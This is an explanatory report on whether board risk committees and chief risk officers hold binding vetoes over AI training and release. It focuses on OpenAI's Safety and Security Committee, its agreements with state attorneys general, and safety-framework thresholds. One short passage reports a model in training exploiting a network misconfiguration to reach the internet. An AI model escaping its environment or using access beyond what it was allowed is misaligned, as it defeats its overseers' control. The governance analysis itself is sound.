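# Board risk committees with a binding veto over AI training and release

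## How AI developers train and release models, and who governs them

A binding veto is the power to stop a decision even when others want to go ahead, and they cannot lawfully override or ignore it. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give a risk committee or a chief risk officer this power over training and releasing models at the companies that build the most capable ones. A risk committee is a committee of the board of directors that oversees risk. A chief risk officer is a senior executive who measures and limits a firm's risks and is independent of the units that take them. The proposals borrow from banks, where risk officers gained standing after the 2008 financial crisis, and from the ethics committees that must approve research on human subjects before it begins.

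### From computing power to release

Developing a large AI model starts with a decision about spending. Training ties up a great many specialised chips for weeks or months, and the company has to reserve them in advance, which leaves fewer for other research and for paying customers. Executives and heads of research normally make this decision. The board tends to see it as a budget line or a large contract, if at all.

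A training run is one continuous use of computing power to produce or further train a model. In pre-training, the model receives an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem. A grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Research staff supervise both stages and save copies of the model, known as checkpoints. They can pause a run, resume it from a checkpoint, or change the tasks halfway through, so there is no single obvious point among the many at which a decision about training could be made.

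The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September 2026 a model still in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration and got limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it currently thinks such training should have no live internet access.

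Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, measure the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold. The company then deploys the model internally, which means using it within the company before release or without releasing it at all. At OpenAI, an internally deployed model can have access to the wider internet, staff Slack messages, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. A model with this access can do damage even if no customer has ever used it.

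Release means making the model available to people outside the company. A developer may give access to a few chosen customers, open the model to anyone with an account, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights that others have already downloaded.

OpenAI divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of who decides. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and may do so without the panel's participation. The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,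 the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the chief executive decide together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The two then report their decision to the board.

At both companies, executives ordinarily make the decision and directors oversee it. The directors have reserve powers, including an OpenAI committee's power to halt releases. The details at OpenAI may be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after one of its models, Astra, came close to a critical level of cyberattack ability.

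### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Both of those documents are safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra requirements. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early official statement of the idea, the UK government asked companies to fix thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each, and be ready to pause development or deployment if the protections were missing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, 11 others have followed, and the frameworks have provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

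OpenAI defines two thresholds in terms of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented route. In biology and chemistry, a High model can give meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to create a known threat. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the entire engineering or synthesis process itself once connected to the right equipment.

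A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, but OpenAI may keep developing it under suitable security. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of such a model until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate. A veto that covered only release would therefore come too late for the models OpenAI considers most dangerous.

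Companies have begun to add training requirements that apply even before a threshold is reached. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Its long-term aim is a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for an AI model.

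Decisions about training and release still require judgment when developers use thresholds, and reasonable people could reach different conclusions from the same test results. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment". In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

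The frameworks also change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, according to GovAI, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the current version, Anthropic promises less if it must act alone, for reasons discussed below. Some of the frameworks' content is now required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, covers much smaller risks, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. But OpenAI (2026) still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and that framework remains a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

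### Stockholders, directors and officers

The people who write and apply these policies work within a structure set by company law. Stockholders elect the company's directors, who together form the board. The board appoints the chief executive and can remove him or her. The chief executive and the other officers, such as the heads of finance and legal affairs, run the company from day to day.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both organised under Delaware law, as are most large US companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business is "managed by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, officers manage the business under the board's direction. The statute also allows a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, to set a different arrangement, which gives those designing a veto some flexibility.

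A board can act through committees of its own members. The legal casebook publisher H2O explains that a Delaware board may delegate almost all its authority to these committees. A risk committee can therefore have power over the chief executive, though it depends for its existence on the full board, whose members answer to the stockholders. A chief risk officer has a weaker position because they are an employee whom someone else in the company can usually dismiss.

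Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the benefit of others rather than themselves. Its two main parts are care, which means informing oneself properly before deciding, and loyalty, which means putting the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of one's own. Directors of an ordinary business corporation may spend money on protecting outsiders only if they can connect the spending to the stockholders' long-run interest.

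A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests with a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, argues that Anthropic's board could probably dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if the directors openly expected a massive loss of shareholder value, provided they had weighed the stockholders' interests by a reasonable process. This is one forum writer's interpretation, not a court ruling. Even if it is right, directors would be allowed to make such a decision but not required to, and they would have wide discretion to decide that releasing a model also serves the public.

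Control by a nonprofit parent goes further, because a nonprofit has no stockholders and its directors owe their duty to its stated mission. A nonprofit that controls a for-profit company can choose the company's directors and so influence everything beneath them. The OpenAI Foundation is OpenAI's nonprofit parent. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group otherwise critical of OpenAI, the operating company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The safety committee is part of the nonprofit's board.

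### What a veto is for, and what could go wrong with it

The people who decide whether to train or release a model gain from going ahead. Release brings the company revenue, investment and prestige, and executives and staff often own shares. If the model then helps someone attack a power grid or create a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a release that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain. But the company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $200 billion, their own expected loss is 2 per cent of that, or $4 billion, so they still expect to profit from the release. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. A binding veto would give the final decision to people with a different stake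 in the outcome, assuming such people can be found and kept.

In a November 2026 lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, and there is some evidence against it. OpenAI reports pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Executives can pause training or delay a release when they choose to, so the argument for a veto concerns the cases in which they would not.

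The opposing worry is that a committee that can only say no may stop useful work and leave AI development to less careful rivals. If people outside the company would gain $30 billion from using the model in the invented release, beyond what they pay, the total gain would rise to $40 billion against expected damage of $20 billion, and stopping the release would be a mistake. Committee members would still have reason to stop it if they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product.

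If another company will soon release a similar model with weaker protections, a veto gives up the model's benefits and prevents little of the harm. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to meet the strictest standards regardless of what others do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. A company that would rather not stop has an interest in believing this argument, but the worry isn't only a pretext. OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its own protections stay stronger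 than the competitor's.

How much weight each side deserves depends on questions that neither argument settles. What legal features make a refusal binding, and do any AI companies already have them? Bank regulators have required risk committees and chief risk officers for years; did the banks that strengthened them become safer? Research ethics boards have long had the power to approve or refuse studies, and their record may show how a risk committee would handle a training run. There are also design choices, such as whether the veto should cover training and internal deployment or only release, and whether a committee's failure to respond should count as approval. The veto might also fail in practice. A court might decline to enforce it, a chief executive or a group of investors might replace the committee's members, or the company might keep decisions from reaching the committee. If the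 veto did hold, how much useful work would it stop or delay, and how much would a second or third veto add to that?

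## What makes a veto binding

A board committee or a risk officer can hold several powers over a company's decisions, and people sometimes call more than one of them a veto. The weakest is a right to be informed. Anthropic's policy gives its board at least this right, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must report their decision to it. Someone with a right to be consulted can give an opinion before the decision, as Microsoft's AETHER Committee does when it advises the company's leadership on AI. Someone with a right to oversee can also demand documents, question staff and criticise what they find. A listed company's audit committee does this with the accounts, while the executives run the business.

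The stronger powers can stop a decision, at least for a while. A power to delay holds it up for a limited time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single US project to build AI that matches people at most tasks, would let any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme risk start a halt, with longer halts requiring increasingly senior approval. If a power to refuse is subject to override, the refusal stands until another body formally sets it aside. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of a contract under which a company's directors could set aside an ethics board's decision if they reached the same voting majority. The strongest power is to refuse with no possibility of override. Meta's Oversight Board has a power of this kind over content on Facebook and Instagram, where its rulings bind the company.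 In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

A veto is binding only if it is final, and it can be final for some people but not others. If the full board can override its risk committee but the chief executive cannot, the veto binds the chief executive but not the board. Anyone who calls a veto binding should therefore say whom it binds.

### Six conditions

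A committee's veto is binding only if its trigger is defined, a rule sets what happens when the committee doesn't respond, the people bound by the veto can't override it, the committee has independent information, its members are protected from removal, and there is a remedy for breach.

A trigger specifies which events bring a decision before the committee. Without one, executives choose what the committee sees. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. AI developers have triggers of a sort. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds and conditions for halting development and deployment. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks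 against 65 criteria and found that many of the conditions were vague. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and often defined thresholds with words like "severe" without giving a way to measure them.

The rules also need to specify what happens if the committee doesn't answer, perhaps because it ran out of time or too few members attended. Under a blocking veto, a decision goes ahead unless the committee objects, while under affirmative approval it has to wait until the committee agrees. If the rules leave this open, executives can treat silence as consent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* discusses an example in OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal law. A government body would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them. A developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline,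 so an agency with too few staff would let models through by default.

For a veto to be binding, the people who want to go ahead must also be unable to override it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fails this condition because the chief executive can decide without the group. A committee would also fail it, though less visibly, if its power came from a company policy that the chief executive could rewrite.

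A committee without its own information can still lawfully refuse a release, but it may not know when it should, because the executives who want the release usually control the evidence about it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold or misrepresent information, supply it late, or hide the important parts in long documents. They suggest that an ethics board cross-check several sources, including whistleblowers and the internal audit team, whose job is to examine the company's practices independently of management. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

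If executives can remove members who veto a training run or release, they can replace them with people who will approve it. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of the substance of a decision. They would also have the ethics board choose its own new members, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction without removing anyone.

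Finally, someone must be able to enforce the refusal if the company ignores it. An ethics board with a contract can at most make the company legally liable, and the liability may be small compared with the gain from release. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. That is one ten-thousandth of the gain from the hypothetical $10 billion release in the previous section. A court order stopping the release would be a much stronger remedy. Without any legal remedy, committee members can publish their refusal or resign, and hope that employees, customers or shareholders respond.

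### Formal and real authority

A committee with a legally perfect veto may still approve whatever executives put in front of it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an explanation by distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions).

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her, such as a board of directors and its management. The two can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one at random. Each party then puts effort into learning what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and a higher probability takes more effort.

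If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes the project he likes best. On average this is worth αB to the principal, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how well his favourite project serves her. She might prefer another project, but she doesn't know which one. Since αB is better than the nothing she would get by refusing, she approves. If neither party learns anything, they do nothing. After subtracting the cost of her effort, g(E), the principal's expected payoff is:

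E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g(E)

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, and the agent learns what the projects are worth 90 per cent of the time and the principal 10 per cent. The principal makes her own choice in 10 per cent of cases, and the agent's choice goes ahead in 81 per cent, even though he has no right to decide. In the remaining 9 per cent nothing happens. The principal could work harder, but becoming informed would improve her expected result by only (1 − αe)B, which here is 46. If α were 0.9, the improvement would be 19. She therefore has less reason to check a well-informed agent's proposals when she can trust him more.

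Part-time directors who review a new AI model are in a similar position. Staff have tested the model for months, and the directors may see a summary shortly before the planned launch. They can't easily tell whether a different test would have found a problem, and if earlier releases went well, they have some reason to trust the executives. Time pressure makes this worse. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing most risk management before the final training run begins, partly to avoid the pressure of release deadlines. A committee that started its review before that run would have more time to learn.

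The comparison is limited because the principal in the model expects to gain, on average, from approving a proposal she doesn't fully understand. A committee that counted only the possible harm from a release would expect no such gain, and would refuse when in doubt. Most directors care about the company's success as well as its risks, so I expect those who share the executives' hopes for the product to be the most inclined to approve.

 

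An uninformed principal can also get information from the agent. If one of the projects would cause her a loss, and the agent can prove which one, she can refuse everything until he rules it out. A committee could do the same by refusing any release that came without a safety case. But this works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other party can verify without effort, and much of the evidence about AI models is harder to verify.

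A veto may reduce what executives tell the committee. In the model, an agent who makes the decision himself always benefits when the principal knows more, but if she can overrule him and their interests differ enough, he does better by keeping her uninformed. By the same reasoning, executives might tell an advisory committee things they would keep from a committee with a veto.

### Three hard cases

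If a risk committee can refuse any release but the full board can dissolve the committee overnight, the refusal binds the chief executive, who cannot dissolve the committee, but only delays a board majority until it can hold a meeting. This could happen with any committee that reports to a board, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does according to The Decoder. Under a blocking veto, a release can go ahead once the committee is dissolved, because no one is left to object. If releases need the committee's affirmative approval, the directors must also repeal that rule. Repeal is easy if the rule is a board resolution and harder if it is in the company's charter, which Delaware directors generally cannot amend without a stockholder vote. Even a weak veto forces the directors to vote on the record, so they can't later claim that nobody warned them.

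In another company, the chief risk officer can refuse a release, but the chief executive can dismiss the chief risk officer. This veto is not binding, because a chief executive who wants the release can lawfully replace the officer with someone who will approve it, without formally overriding the refusal. An officer who foresees dismissal may also never refuse. The company could fix this by giving the risk committee sole power to dismiss the officer, and by keeping any refusal in force until that committee lifts it.

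A committee that has never refused anything is the hardest to judge. Its members may be rubber-stamping, or executives may be so sure of a refusal that they never submit a dangerous model. The committee has the same legal power either way, so a binding veto does not guarantee real authority. Its voting record is weak evidence of which explanation is right. A committee prepared to refuse one in 20 of the releases it sees would still approve 20 in a row about 36 per cent of the time, assuming the cases were independent. Better evidence is whether executives withdrew or changed proposals after the committee's questions, and whether its members ever asked for tests that management had not offered. If neither happened, rubber-stamping is the more likely explanation.

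### Proposals for AI developers

Much of the early case for bringing risk committees and chief risk officers to AI developers comes from Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI with a background in law. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model common in banking. Researchers and product managers handle the risks of their own work, risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This would let the officer warn directors about a release, but Schuett does not propose a power to stop one. He found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. He treated its failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it and its continuing popularity as weak evidence in its favour.

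In their 2023 paper on ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues think that binding decisions would probably make a board more effective and the company's commitment more credible, but they expect many companies to resist giving up so much power. They consider a binding internal board very difficult, if not impossible, to create, and see more promise in a separate organisation that has a contract with the company. But the internal board they describe consists of employees. A committee of directors can exercise power that the full board has delegated to it, so their doubts about internal boards don't directly apply.

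Schuett also led a survey that supporters of these structures can cite, though it supports a veto less than it might seem to. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied. Of the 37 who answered about a board risk committee, 81.1 per cent agreed that companies should have one. Of the 38 who answered about a chief risk officer, 78.9 per cent agreed. Both figures are slightly below the 85.2 per cent average across all practices, and about a tenth of respondents to each question said they didn't know.

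The survey described the committee as overseeing risk management and the officer as responsible for it, but gave neither a power to refuse. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. A much larger share, 92.2 per cent, agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the statement did not specify who would order the pause. The suggestion closest to a veto came from one respondent, who proposed controls to prevent any person or group from deploying an advanced system after the company's governance bodies had found it potentially harmful.

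More recent proposals differ in how much power they give those who oversee risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* makes the chief risk officer accountable for the risk management process but leaves the risk decisions to others. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that Congress give a civilian-led board of technical experts legal authority to permit or disallow the project's actions. After a halt, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before they resumed training. This comes close to a binding veto over training as well as deployment, but the board's authority would come from a statute for a national project, so a private company would need another legal basis.

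Companies' published frameworks fall short of even the more modest proposals. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found it unclear from the frameworks who made the final decision or could veto one. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. The scores cover only the published frameworks, so some companies may have clearer rules in internal documents or charters.

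## The approval and veto powers AI companies have today

Based on public evidence, OpenAI comes closer than any other large AI developer to having a binding board-level veto. Most of that evidence is in promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, when it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. Little of it is in the company's own safety framework. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which holds the power, began in 2024 as an advisory body that included the chief executive.

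### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI's board could reverse safety decisions before the committee existed. The first Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, gave it that power and let the chief executive or a designee make decisions by default (OpenAI, 2023). The board would also automatically receive a monthly report on model risks and the documents it needed for oversight.

The board formed the SSC in May 2024, weeks after the chief executive, Sam Altman, dismantled a team working on AI safety, according to Fortune (2024). Two prominent safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that same month. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee's first members as Bret Taylor, who was chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and had 90 days to produce the first set. It was a weak check on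 Altman because he was a member. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined while OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

By September, Altman and Taylor were no longer on the list. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI named Kolter chair of what it now called an independent oversight committee. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its safety concerns.

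The announcement leaves unclear whether the committee could use this power alone. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which could mean that either body could delay a release or that the committee needed the board's support. The directors formally granted the authority in a written resolution on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, but OpenAI did not publish the resolution.

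### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the change after OpenAI accepted a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fuller account of the position of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), mainly in paragraphs 8 to 11 and 14.

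On safety and security issues, paragraph 8 allows the PBC's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule also applies to SSC members when they act in that role. It is part of the PBC's charter, and paragraph 7 bars the company from amending that part without the nonprofit's written approval.

Directors would break the rule if they approved a dangerous release because a delay would upset investors, but the rule doesn't require them to refuse. They could still vote for the release if they sincerely believed that people would benefit from having the model soon, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor.

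Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC in the nonprofit and requires the nonprofit and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board has no automatic authority over another corporation's managers, so its authority over the PBC comes largely from this contract. OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general a copy of the contract and any material amendment.

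Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything extra they receive about safety. These rights would not entitle him to a worrying test result that executives kept from the PBC's board.

Paragraph 11 comes closest to an outright veto. The committee can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within the company's risk thresholds. Members therefore don't have to show that staff misapplied the framework. They could refuse a model that had passed every test because they thought the tests were poor.

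As far as these texts show, neither the chief executive nor the PBC's board can override such a refusal. The full board of the nonprofit that controls the PBC probably can, since the SSC is one of its committees. The memorandum does not forbid the full board from replacing the committee's members or reducing its powers. The nonprofit must notify the California attorney general before materially changing those powers, but it does not need his consent.

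It is also unclear whether the committee's silence counts as consent, which depends on the contract's wording. "Approval" suggests an affirmative approval rule, under which a release has to wait for the committee's agreement. But the right is only an "effective" one, and it must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. If the practice was to brief the committee and go ahead unless it objected, OpenAI could argue that the contract preserves a blocking veto.

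### Does the power reach training?

The public texts can be read two ways. Paragraph 9 supports a wide power because it refers to the committee's oversight of "model development and deployment", and development ordinarily includes training. The approval right applies to company actions "relating to safety and security as described above", so it seems to have the same scope. Paragraph 11 also lets the committee require mitigation measures in general, which could include pausing a training run.

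Several details suggest a narrower power. The passage about development concerns overseeing and reviewing "processes and practices", which is different from approving individual training runs. The only stopping power the memorandum names is over releases, and the phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release was the most severe measure the parties had in mind. The practice OpenAI had described in 2024 was also about delaying releases.

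Suppose OpenAI's researchers want to continue a reinforcement learning run on a model that may be close to the Critical threshold. On the wide reading, they need the committee's agreement first. On the narrow reading, the committee can review and criticise how the company manages such runs, but it can't stop this one. It would have to wait until the company proposed to release the model. Internal deployment raises the same problem because it is a form of deployment but not a release.

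The contract and the 2024 resolution could settle this, but neither was public in September 2026. When the restructuring was completed, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged that the committee's powers seemed broad but were either poorly defined or defined in documents that outsiders couldn't read. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI still had not explained what it counted as a safety and security decision, or confirmed that the contractual right remained in place. It pointed out that OpenAI could easily answer the first question by disclosing the relevant clause. Until OpenAI does so, the committee's power over releases is well supported, but a power over training is only a plausible reading.

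### A different account in OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a smaller role and leaves final decisions to the chief executive or a designee. The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports. Under the framework, the board can reverse a decision, but the SSC cannot.

The framework and the memorandum can both be accurate if the framework describes how the company reaches a decision and the committee can then block it. But they suggest different defaults. Under the framework, a release goes ahead unless the board reverses the chief executive's decision, whereas a true approval right would keep that decision from taking effect until the committee agrees.

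The framework also predates the restructuring. As Not For Private Gain observed, it doesn't account for OpenAI now having two entities with two boards, so a reader can't tell which of them is "the Board" that may reverse a decision. The framework's age doesn't fully explain its omissions, because in May 2026, seven months after the agreements, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and referred readers to the same 2025 passage for details of deployment governance. An employee who relied on the two published frameworks would not learn that the SSC can halt a release.

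The committee's say over the rules is also unclear. In 2024 OpenAI planned an integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department manages changes, and OpenAI presents material ones to the SSC "for oversight". Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leaders. If executives write the thresholds and decide which models need a full review, they influence what the committee learns, even though it can refuse a model that meets them.

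The newer text is also weaker on information. The 2025 passage on the SSC omits the 2023 promise to send the board documents without a request. It relies on the committee to require what it needs, but a committee can only ask for a report on a problem it suspects.

### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence of what the SSC does comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for information or data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, called it encouraging and rated OpenAI as compliant with the commitment to let the committee require mitigations.

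By the tests in the previous section, this is evidence against rubber-stamping. The committee asked for material that management had not supplied, and releases were delayed until the committee received it. This is also consistent with a final review before release, which an approval right would require. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter did not identify the models or explain the committee's concerns, and he described requests for delay, not refusals. If executives agreed each time, perhaps because a short delay did them little harm, the committee's power to block a release the chief executive wants has not yet been tested.

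Critics doubt that the committee can examine the company closely enough. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, signed by staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and of Encode AI, found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the SSC. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give out grants and run its operations, and it still had no chief executive. The group also could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face incident that summer, though OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation.

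Employees of the PBC may assist the committee even though there is no public evidence of it, and OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would meet regularly with the company's safety and security teams. But those teams work for the executives whose proposals the committee reviews. Taylor, who chairs both boards, did little to ease this concern when he testified at the same trial. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

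Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the services and people it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit's directors have not asked for them.

### Who sits on the committee

In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six included D'Angelo, an SSC member, because Quora's chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.

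Paragraph 8 applies the same mission-only rule to safety decisions on either board. But a director who sits on both boards and has helped plan a product's launch at the PBC may find it hard to judge the launch afresh a week later for the nonprofit. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want fast growth, because it owns a large stake in the PBC and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this financial interest could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models.

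On 9 September 2026 OpenAI added a director, Paul Christiano, who is much harder to suspect of complacency. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

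Christiano has joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, made him one of its directors but only a non-voting observer on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC), although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards. He should therefore see much of what the PBC's directors see without sharing responsibility for the business. He remains a government adviser, but in that job he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

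Christiano's appointment probably settles a commitment that critics had said was unfulfilled. Delaware required at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the PBC's board within a year of the restructuring, and Kolter and Christiano make two. California's wording is slightly different. In paragraph 14, OpenAI promised that, in addition to the chair, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" means someone already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. The attorney general could reasonably decide that an independent newcomer meets the purpose of the promise better than an existing director who gives up a seat.

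If the committee's other members are still those OpenAI named in 2024, three of its five members also sit on the PBC's board and can outvote Kolter and Christiano, even after Christiano's appointment. The nonprofit's full board could alter the committee's powers, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. Christiano can ask better technical questions than most directors and can dissent publicly, but he can't halt a release on his own.

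OpenAI has said little in answer to the criticism. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement presented the appointment as building on the commitments to the attorneys general, and argued that governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. It did not mention staff for the committee, the contract or the 2024 resolution. Two days later, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that the SSC had the final say on releasing models such as Astra. It also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and that OpenAI had not replied when the news site TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view.

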